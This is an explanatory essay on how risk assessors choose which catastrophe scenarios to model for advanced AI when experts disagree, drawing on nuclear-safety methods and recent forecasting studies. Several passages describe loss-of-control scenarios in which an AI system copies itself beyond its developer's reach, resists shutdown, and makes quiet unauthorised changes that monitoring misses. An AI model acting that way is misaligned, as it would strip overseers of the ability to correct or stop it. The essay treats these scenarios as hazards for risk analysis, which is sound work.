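# Choosing which catastrophe scenarios to model when experts disagree about the basic mechanisms

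## What a scenario set is and what the experts disagree about

Catastrophic risk assessment is the practice of working out how a hazard or technology could cause very large harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Governments do it for earthquakes, pandemics and attacks, and AI developers now do it for their most capable systems. Assessors work with scenarios, each of which describes a chain of events from a starting condition to a harm. It is easy to list dozens of scenarios for AI, but modelling one properly takes experts, data and weeks of work, so assessors model only a handful. This handful is called the scenario set, and it has to represent the whole risk.

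Choosing which scenarios to model is awkward but manageable for a dam or a chemical plant, because engineers mostly agree about how such things fail. Experts on advanced AI have no such agreement. Some expect AI systems to pursue goals of their own and push people aside. Others find that explanation weak, and worry about something else or worry much less. An assessor who picks five scenarios therefore takes a position in the dispute before anyone has estimated a probability.

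### Risk as a list of triplets

A definition from the early days of nuclear risk analysis makes the problem easy to see. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole list:

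R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence", because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They wanted a curve instead. For any level of damage x, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad, taking care that no event sits in two scenarios at once:

P(damage ≥ x) = sum of pᵢ over all scenarios with xᵢ ≥ x

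Leaving a scenario out has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. Suppose an assessor models three scenarios: a 1% chance of 100 deaths, a 0.1% chance of 10,000 and a 0.01% chance of a million. The estimated chance of a million deaths or more is then 0.01%. Now suppose the assessor dropped a fourth scenario for lack of time, and it had a 0.5% chance of causing a million deaths. The correct figure was 0.51%, about fifty times higher. Nobody had argued that the fourth scenario was impossible, and a reader of the finished curve cannot tell that it was left out.

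Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of nuclear power plants, had already made this complaint by 1981. They said they would never trust the result because the list of possible accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is infinite and proposed a partial remedy, which was to add a category called "other" for everything nobody has thought of and give it a probability too. The residual is the share of the risk outside the modelled scenarios. To estimate it, they used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They noted that some evidence is always available, because any scenario that had already happened would be on the list, so no unlisted scenario has happened yet.

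That evidence is strong in an industry with a long record and very weak in AI. Suppose unlisted disasters strike at a steady rate of one per hundred years of operation. The chance of seeing none in a thousand reactor-years is about 0.005%, so a clean record nearly rules out that rate. But the chance of seeing none in three years of capable AI agents is 97%, so a clean record barely changes how credible that rate is. The AI systems of the past three years are also a poor guide to the next ones.

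### Loss of control, CBRN misuse and what people dispute about them

Much of the work on catastrophic AI risk concerns two families of scenario. In the first, loss of control, people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions cause serious harm. In a typical version, developers train a system that is better than they are at planning and at writing software, but its goals differ from the ones they intended. It copies itself to computers they can't reach, gathers money and computing power, and resists shutdown because that would interfere with its goals.

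CBRN misuse is people using AI to cause harm by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means. For example, an AI model might guide a small group that wants to release a pathogen but lacks the skill through the steps. Analysts use "uplift" for the resulting increase in the chance of success or the number of attempts. The two families can overlap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) separated "weapons and cyberattacks" from "dangerous capabilities" in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but conceded that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

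Experts can disagree about such scenarios over a number, over the mechanism, or over what counts as the harm.

The size of future losses from AI-assisted fraud is in doubt, but many forecasters give roughly the same causal account of it, involving deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Two forecasters who expect $50 billion and $93 billion can share a model and disagree about its inputs. Disputes over the size of the uplift in a CBRN scenario are often about inputs too.

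Experts disagree about the mechanism in the loss-of-control scenario. The scenario depends on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding destruction. Only people who accept the hypothesis see a causal path from capable AI to disaster. This disagreement is structural, because no adjustment to a model's inputs will resolve it.

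Experts disagree about which harms count as catastrophic. In one scenario, AI helps a regime take permanent control of the world and everybody survives. Saeri and colleagues listed "authoritarian lock-in" as a catastrophic outcome. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues counted only human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for at least a million years. Two experts using these different definitions could agree on every step of the lock-in scenario and still give opposite answers about whether catastrophe is likely.

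An assessor can use a wider range when experts disagree about a number. If they disagree about what counts as harm, the assessor can set a definition before asking anyone for a probability. Disagreement about a mechanism is harder to handle because it affects whether a scenario belongs on the list at all.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the most direct test of how deeply experts disagree. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding forecasting records, and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Because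 the researchers chose people who disagreed, the group medians show how far apart informed people can be but provide little evidence of what the typical expert thinks.

The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that should be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100.

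The two groups' estimates hardly moved. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which narrowed the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold. Even that overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

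Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Differing expectations about the next few years explain little of it. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two camps also wanted different evidence, so research that resolved one camp's doubts would often leave the other's unchanged. The concerned group's top cruxes were about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking.

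Rosenberg and colleagues traced the gap to four questions:

- How long will it take until AI far exceeds people in every relevant domain?
- How common will it be for AI systems to develop goals that might lead to human extinction?
- Would killing every living human remain difficult for an advanced AI?
- How adequately will society respond to the danger?

The question about timing is a dispute over a number. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, so the sceptics also expected AI to become highly capable. The other questions are mostly about mechanism.

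The definition of harm mattered as much as any of them. Both groups also estimated the probability of a broader set of AI-caused outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. An assessor who frames the task as "severe harm from AI, eventually" can therefore expect both groups to accept that there is something to model, whereas "extinction by 2100" divides them on that question.

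The two groups' disagreement reflected differences of outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Kaplan and Garrick had held that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. After two months of shared reading, the groups' assessments were still far from identical, but the participants also had decades of experience they did not share.

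The forecasts date from spring 2023, so some can now be compared with later events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated it, superforecasters by more. That counts against the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, on timing, and the forecast of 2450 now looks hard to defend. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will acquire dangerous goals or whether exterminating a dispersed species is difficult.

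Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suspects that loose vocabulary accounts for part of the 250-fold gap. A person who says 0.25 may have solid evidence on both sides, balanced one to three, or almost no evidence with the same balance. Lohn illustrates this with a die that has three hidden faces, one visible star and two visible blanks. One can defend 1/6, 1/3 or 4/6 as the answer to slightly different questions about rolling a star. Single numbers from either camp are therefore less informative than they look. But loose vocabulary probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because these participants had a precise definition of the harm and eight weeks to find out what their opponents meant.

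### What larger panels add

Saeri and colleagues asked many more people about many more risks in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 finished all three rounds. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

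The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks had 21.0%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

These figures are far above the sceptics' 0.12%, and the definition of catastrophe explains much of the gap. Catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to rights and democracy, so a risk could qualify without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025, so five such years would total more than $100 billion, although AI is responsible for only part of that. Saeri and colleagues had started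 with a threshold of $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already caused more damage than that every year.

Other features of the design probably push the numbers up. Experts could nominate themselves, and they rated only the risks in their own specialities, so each figure comes from between 34 and 163 people. The 18 probabilities cannot be added together, since one event might count under several headings. An assessor can learn from the study that specialists see many routes to very large harm, including some, like power centralisation (18.0%), that fit neither loss of control nor CBRN misuse. The experts disagreed most about how much probability to place on the catastrophic level, which is the part of the scale that matters most for choosing scenarios.

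The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its expert panel in waves, and the forecasts cover harms that fall between these definitions. In the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast harms of very different sizes. For the largest harms, the experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. AI is a capable assistant by 2030 in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

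| Source | Harm counted | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2025–2030 | Experts 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
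| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from one AI-driven event | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |

Surprisingly, in the last row, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about a disaster of modest size, so general optimism about AI doesn't explain why the two groups disagree about extinction. They disagree about whether bad events grow into enormous ones. Some panellists expected early disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before deaths reached a tenth of humanity, and others did not.

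The panel's forecasters most often expected the smaller events to be caused by cyberattacks or by errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They put deliberate weaponisation by people in a lower tier, alongside transport accidents. A scenario set containing only loss of control and CBRN misuse would leave out the causes these forecasters mentioned most.

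### Two pictures of the world in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 two groups published accounts of where AI is heading that would lead an assessor to very different lists.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance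 that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their case rests on several extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some of these rely on data from the same company, and METR's range for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3. The group's most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November, which is a reason to doubt the model, though the forecast was too cautious. All of this concerns capability, and the step from capability to catastrophe is a separate claim about mechanism. Lifland and colleagues hold that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position.

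Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call advanced AI transformative. The disagreement is about what happens after a capability exists. They think the pace of AI's effects on society depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the technology. They reject the idea that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, calling it technological determinism. They see alignment as one defence among many, and resilience, the capacity of institutions to absorb shocks, as the most neglected. Two of the three set out the underlying position in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and resist treating it as a separate species.

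Faster progress in the laboratory does not settle this argument, since Kapoor and colleagues never based their position on slow progress. A compromise does not work either. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is so hard to find. The two accounts differ on whether human institutions would hold back a very capable AI, so a scenario that only moves the date to halfway between them describes a process that neither side believes in.

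An assessor persuaded by Lifland and colleagues would model an automated research programme inside one company that produces a misaligned successor, with a few months to notice the problem, and perhaps the theft of the model by a foreign state. One persuaded by Kapoor and colleagues would spend more of the budget on modelling how hospitals, power grids and courts cope with attacks and errors as AI spreads. Each set leaves out the other's central scenarios, which in effect gives them a probability of zero. Averaging the two camps' probabilities, 0.001 and 0.25, would not fix the omission, because an average doesn't identify which chain of events to model.

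### What the law asks for

Some developers now have a legal reason to do this work. Measure 3.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model systemic risks from the most advanced models using "state of the art" methods. California's SB 53 likewise calls on frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks. Neither specifies which scenarios to choose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the Code never defines the state of the art and that the field has no consensus on what it is.

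They also explain why developers cannot simply borrow a method from nuclear power or aerospace. Engineers in those industries can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose AI system operates in open-ended settings, and experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values that go into them. Existing analyses mostly describe that disagreement in words and don't give it an explicit probability. A company that builds its whole set from one of the November pictures could therefore claim, with some justification, that it had modelled the risk.

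## Mapping the possible scenarios and cutting them to a few

An assessor can avoid starting from one camp's preferred scenario by laying out the possible scenarios first and choosing among them afterwards. Engineers have several methods for laying them out, though none removes structural disagreement. Some methods keep a disputed scenario on the list until somebody gives a reason for removing it, while others can drop it before anyone has discussed it.

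### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top, asks what could directly cause it, and then asks the same question about each cause. Causes that must all occur meet at an AND gate. Causes that are each sufficient alone meet at an OR gate. If the causes are independent, their probabilities combine like this:

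AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In a much simplified fault tree for loss of control, the top event is that an AI system runs for a month on computers its developer can't reach. The system has to copy itself out, and then either the monitoring software has to miss the copy or the staff have to fail to act. If the chances of these three events are 2%, 30% and 10%, the OR gate gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%, and the AND gate gives the top event a chance of 0.02 × 0.37 = 0.74%.

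This tree has two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. One is copying plus blind monitoring, and the other is copying plus inactive staff. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests using cut sets to decide which pathways to quantify first. Both sets here include copying, so a developer who prevented it would block both.

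An event tree starts from a trigger and runs forward, branching wherever a defence might hold or fail. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model that writes very convincing phishing messages. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The endings range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Analysts often use an event tree for the sequence together with a fault tree for the chance that each defence fails.

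Working backward from a harm can reveal triggers too dull for anyone to have written a story about, but the analyst must first decide which harms matter. An analyst who starts from human extinction will miss scenarios that end in permanent dictatorship. Working forward from a trigger can reveal unexpected outcomes, but only for triggers already on the list. Both methods require the analyst to have a mechanism in mind before drawing a branch, so someone who rejects instrumental convergence would leave out branches that another analyst thinks essential. Experts often overlook what is missing from a finished tree. Jackson and colleagues add that the field has not agreed which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, so two groups modelling the same scenario may struggle to compare their results.

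### Grids, and who chooses the axes

To build a grid, the analyst picks a few attributes, lists the possible values of each, and treats every combination as a candidate scenario. This can produce combinations that nobody would have thought of, but it also produces a great many candidates, since seven attributes with three values each give 2,187.

The choice of attributes can decide a disputed question before any scenarios are cut. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines a misaligned motive, a capability that enables harm and a way of evading monitoring. All 400 of its test cases (20 scenarios with 20 variants each) include a misaligned motive. That is sensible for testing how models behave, but an assessor who used the same grid to map AI risk would be assuming the mechanism that experts dispute.

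*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) starts with the controls around an AI system. It lists unsafe control actions and uses a language model to generate about 250 scenarios in which they could occur. These are too detailed to be useful, so a separate instance of the model groups them into about 30 general types. In one, the controller sees accurately what the AI is doing but has no category for the harm it is causing. In another, the controller stops checking outputs because the AI has a good track record.

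Neither of those types requires an AI with goals of its own, so a sceptic about power-seeking could accept both. Grouping also keeps a scenario from being dropped for lack of precedent. But one general type can contain routes with very different probabilities and consequences, which makes it easy to overlook a rare, severe route grouped with a common, mild one.

### Written reasons for leaving things out

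Nuclear waste assessors have even less history to draw on than AI assessors, because they have to judge how a repository will behave over at least 10,000 years. For the planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, they compiled a long list of "features, events and processes" that might affect it after closure. A crack in the rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event and corrosion is a process. They then decided which items to include and built classes of scenario from them.

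The assessors had to give a reason for each exclusion. US rules let them leave out an event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years. They could also exclude an item whose effects would be too small to matter. They took this requirement seriously. The Office of Civilian Radioactive Waste Management's *Features, Events, and Processes in UZ Flow and Transport*, on water moving through the rock, was extensively revised, partly to give "more detailed exclusion arguments". A correction notice for *Features, Events, and Processes for the Total System Performance Assessment* changes a single screening decision to "Excluded – low consequence".

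Splitting an event into variants can bring it under a numerical threshold. If an event with a one in 2,000 chance of happening is split into ten equally likely variants, each has a one in 20,000 chance, and all ten fall below the threshold. Analysts can prevent this by adding up the variants' probabilities before comparing them with the threshold. *Screening Analysis of Criticality Features, Events, and Processes for License Application* (2004) covers the chance of an accidental nuclear chain reaction in the waste, whether from gradual decay, earthquakes, falling rock or volcanic activity, and compares the total probability for each waste package with the legal criterion.

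Under this system, a disputed scenario stays in until someone justifies removing it. The nuclear threshold is one in 100 million per year. The median sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, which averages about one in 64,000 per year. That is more than a thousand times the threshold, so even the sceptics' figure would keep the scenario on the list.

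An AI assessor probably couldn't use a threshold this low, because hardly anything would fall below it and the budget would run out. But the written reasons would be useful with any threshold. If a company leaves out loss of control because it doubts the mechanism, an outsider can read that and dispute it. The *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the Energy Department's safety analysis report, includes a table of published estimates of the chance that a volcanic event would hit the repository, so readers can compare them.

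### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

The research organisation SaferAI has published one of the most detailed methods for choosing AI scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

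They start with a grid of actor, target and vector (the type of attack). The actors come from a five-level scale by the research institute RAND, which runs from hobbyist hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The targets come from official lists of critical infrastructure, and the American list has 16 sectors. The seven vectors, which include phishing and malware, come from an earlier study of real incidents. That makes 5 × 16 × 7 = 560 combinations.

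The assessors then narrow the grid by favouring combinations that have been common in the past, while allowing a few novel elements for variety. They also remove implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets.

From what remains, they choose scenarios that show the different ways AI could help an attacker. "Capability" covers attacks that AI would make more effective, and "throughput" covers attacks it would make more numerous. "Novelty" covers attacks that used to be impossible, for example because AI can now probe a bank's defences faster and on a larger scale than people could. Cybersecurity experts check the choices throughout.

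The actual cyber study was less mechanical than this suggests. Murray and colleagues merged the 16 sectors into four types of target and rewrote the list of vectors, because phishing, for instance, is only one step in an attack. They also removed near-duplicates and any scenario where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. After several rounds with four experts, they had nine scenarios:

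| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Businesses with money or data | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| OC2 | Businesses with money or data | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords |
| OC2 | Businesses with money or data | Stealing login details, which other criminals then use |
| OC3 | Businesses with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small enterprise | Ransomware |
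| OC3 | Large enterprise | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage |

The researchers included small and large versions of an attack to test whether AI lets the same attackers go after bigger victims. They kept the list short so they could model each scenario in detail. People who know both AI and the subject are scarce, and estimating one model can take them up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore asked human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and used language models instead for the other eight.

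Six of the nine scenarios involve the same type of target, and none involves the group that includes transport and emergency services. A different nine could have given a different picture of how much AI helps attackers, because the results varied a lot between scenarios. AI available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and lowered it in espionage and in ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the way the language models estimated uncertainty.

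### What the filters do to a disputed scenario

Murray and colleagues believe their method also suits loss of control and CBRN misuse. A modeler could apply it, for example, to the typical loss-of-control scenario, in which an AI agent escapes its developer and resists shutdown.

A scenario in which AI agents are the actors could not be placed on the actor scale, because every level describes human attackers. Even if the assessor added a row for AI agents before filtering, the scenario would have no past catastrophes to support it at the history filter. It would be kept only if it got one of the few places for novel elements.

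The next criterion is plausibility. Experts can agree that hobbyists don't break into well-defended military networks, but they disagree about whether an AI would try to escape, so the outcome depends on who is on the panel. A panel of people who think like the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues might drop the scenario as unrealistic, and a panel from the concerned group would probably keep it. The disagreement should show up as a wide range of probabilities, but this step turns it into a yes or a no. The novelty criterion might have kept the scenario in, but the assessor applies it only to scenarios that have passed the earlier criteria.

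CBRN misuse would be easier to accept as plausible, since few people doubt that someone might want to release a pathogen. The history filter would still count against it, because such mass-casualty attacks are so rare.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards historically common scenarios. Experts had suggested to them that AI might produce wholly new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with AI worms. Murray and colleagues defend the bias by arguing that they are looking only 12 months ahead, and that novel scenarios are likely to be a fairly small part of the risk in that time.

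This defence is fair for ordinary cybercrime, since most of next year's attacks will probably resemble this year's, but it is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose familiar attacks cost $200 billion a year, and there is a 1% chance of an unprecedented attack that costs $30 trillion. That one scenario has an expected cost of $300 billion, more than all the familiar attacks combined.

Such scenarios are also hard to put back because the method estimates how much AI increases an existing risk. If an attack never happens today, the starting number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues conclude that entirely novel threats need "a different risk modeling approach". An assessor who wants to cover such threats should reserve places for them before applying the filters.

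### Starting from what the system can do

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system. Probabilistic risk assessment is the approach that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chance of accidents by tracing sequences of failures. In the AI version, assessors search for hazards under four headings:

- capabilities, such as planning
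- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions or parts of nature that might suffer

Each heading divides into groups, then into specific aspects, then into hazard clusters and individual hazards. Assessors add their own hazards at the lower levels, because Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI might cause harm.

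Their main technique for finding scenarios is bottleneck analysis. The assessor takes one aspect of the system, imagines it at the highest plausible level, holds the others fixed and asks what new harms become possible. For an AI agent with modest knowledge and limited access to other computers, the assessor could ask how good its planning would have to become before it could deceive its operators over several weeks. The assessor can then ask the same about its access, with its planning fixed. As a further step, the assessor examines how the aspects interact, since two that are tolerable separately may be dangerous together.

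Assessors also consider both harm that an AI causes through competence, such as skilfully carrying out a plan nobody wanted, and harm that it causes through incompetence, such as misreading a sensor. This distinction is useful when experts disagree about mechanisms, because those who doubt that AI will seek power may still worry a great deal about its mistakes. Assessors list scenarios of both types, whether or not they have a precedent.

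Wisakanto and colleagues give up depth by using broad bands for likelihood and severity, whereas SaferAI models each step of an attack. They do so because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming". Their criticism is fair, because an assessor who can afford five detailed models still has to choose which five scenarios to model.

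The two approaches are more compatible than this exchange suggests. An assessor could use the aspects to build the list of scenarios, explain each cut in writing as the nuclear waste assessors did, and apply SaferAI's detailed modelling only to the scenarios that remain. This would not settle the dispute about power-seeking, but it would make the dispute visible in the likelihood bands.

### Typical cases and worst cases

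A few scenarios have to stand in for many, either as representative scenarios or as bounding ones. A representative scenario is a typical member of a group. If one ransomware attack on a small firm resembles thousands of others, an assessor can study it closely and scale up the results. A bounding scenario is at least as bad as anything else in its group, so defences that can cope with it should also cope with the rest. For example, a dam spillway that can carry the largest credible flood can also carry smaller ones.

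An assessor who treats a bounding scenario as typical will overestimate the total harm, and one who designs defences around a typical scenario will be unprepared for a severe one. Bounding scenarios also work only if the smaller cases are milder versions of the same problem, as they are with floods. Britain's planning for an influenza pandemic relied on a similar assumption.

American reactor regulators relied on planning for the worst case until 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that regulators and industry had naturally asked, "What is the worst kind of equipment failure that can occur?" One answer was a break in a huge pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Engineers studied such breaks thoroughly and designed plants to survive them. According to the Commission, people came to believe that if they could control the large breaks, they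 didn't need to analyse lesser accidents.

*An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979) describes how the accident in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began with an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction". Kemeny had chaired the commission that investigated the accident. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed, so the leak went on for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators feared that the system was filling with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The reactor suffered severe damage.

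Planning for the largest break had left the plant poorly prepared for a small leak. A large break develops so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, so engineers had concentrated on the equipment. A small leak develops slowly enough for people to intervene, but they can also misunderstand what is happening and make it worse. Small failures are also likely to occur much more often.

Scenario choice was only one cause of the accident. The US government's audit office reviewed eight investigations, and GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reports that most investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures. Pigford, one of the commissioners, pointed out in *Supplemental View* that analysts had studied and predicted this type of accident beforehand, though he agreed that it needed more emphasis. The small leak had therefore been identified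 as a scenario, but regulators paid it too little attention because they were so focused on the large one.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by preparing only for a sudden and obvious escape. Automatic shutdown might deal with that, but it would do much less about an agent that makes small unauthorised changes for weeks while every dashboard looks normal, because the outcome then depends on whether staff notice the changes and understand them.

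### How much is missing

Small leaks were a known type of accident, but with AI, nobody can tell how much of the risk is missing from the list. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray and Wisakanto, report that there are no objective criteria for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attackers and methods. Loss of control has no historical analogues to check a list against. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the risk, because they count only the scenarios somebody chose to model.

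A lower bound can still help an assessor compare two safeguards or find the most dangerous known pathway, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. If the modelled scenarios add up to a 2% chance of catastrophe a year, the assessor can conclude only that the risk is at least 2%, so a regulator still cannot tell whether it is below 3%.

Even "at least" holds only if the estimates for the individual scenarios are not too high and the scenarios do not overlap. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that adding up overlapping routes does not generally produce a probability. Suppose one scenario has a 1.2% chance, another has a 0.8% chance, and there is a 0.3% chance that both happen. The chance of at least one is then 1.7%, not 2%. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap so that they miss fewer hazards. This is a good way to search for scenarios,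 but it means the results should not simply be added up.

To get from the modelled risk to the whole risk, an assessor has to estimate the residual. If M is the probability from the modelled scenarios and c is the share of the total risk they cover, then:

total risk = M ÷ c

Suppose the modelled scenarios carry a combined risk, M, of 2% a year, and the assessor thinks they cover between 40% and 80% of the total risk. The total is then between 2.5% (2 ÷ 0.8) and 5% (2 ÷ 0.4), so the scenarios left out add between 0.5 and 3 percentage points. If the limit on total risk is 3%, the system passes if coverage is above two-thirds and fails if it is below. Even very careful modelling of the chosen scenarios can't determine whether coverage is above or below two-thirds.

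The coverage share is itself a judgement, and a slightly circular one, because estimating it requires some idea of the total risk. Structural disagreement makes this worse. Suppose the set contains only CBRN misuse and cyberattacks, with a combined modelled risk of 2% a year. Someone who finds loss of control far-fetched might say that the set covers 80% of the total risk, which would make the total 2.5% a year. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger might say 10%, which would make the total 20% a year. Their totals would differ by a factor of eight even if they agreed on every number in the model.

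Leaving out the residual because any figure for it looks invented amounts to guessing zero, which is almost certainly too low. Murray and colleagues did something similar within each scenario when they set the "leak" term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they had not captured every route. Modellers normally add this term to an OR gate to allow for routes they haven't included. If two known routes have success rates of 10% and 20%, the gate gives 28%, and adding a 5% leak raises that to 31.6%. An assessor does better to publish the modelled total alongside a range for coverage and the reasons for that range, so that a reader who disagrees can put in another figure and redo the division.

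## How vivid and detailed stories distort the choice

Experts deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to keep often have little to go on except the stories themselves. A story about an AI system escaping its developer might include the month it happened, the engineer who dismissed a warning and the rented computers where a copy of the system ran. These details make the story easier to believe but less likely to happen as told. Assessors who pick the most convincing scenarios will therefore tend to pick the best-told stories, even when other scenarios are more likely.

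### The arithmetic of a plot

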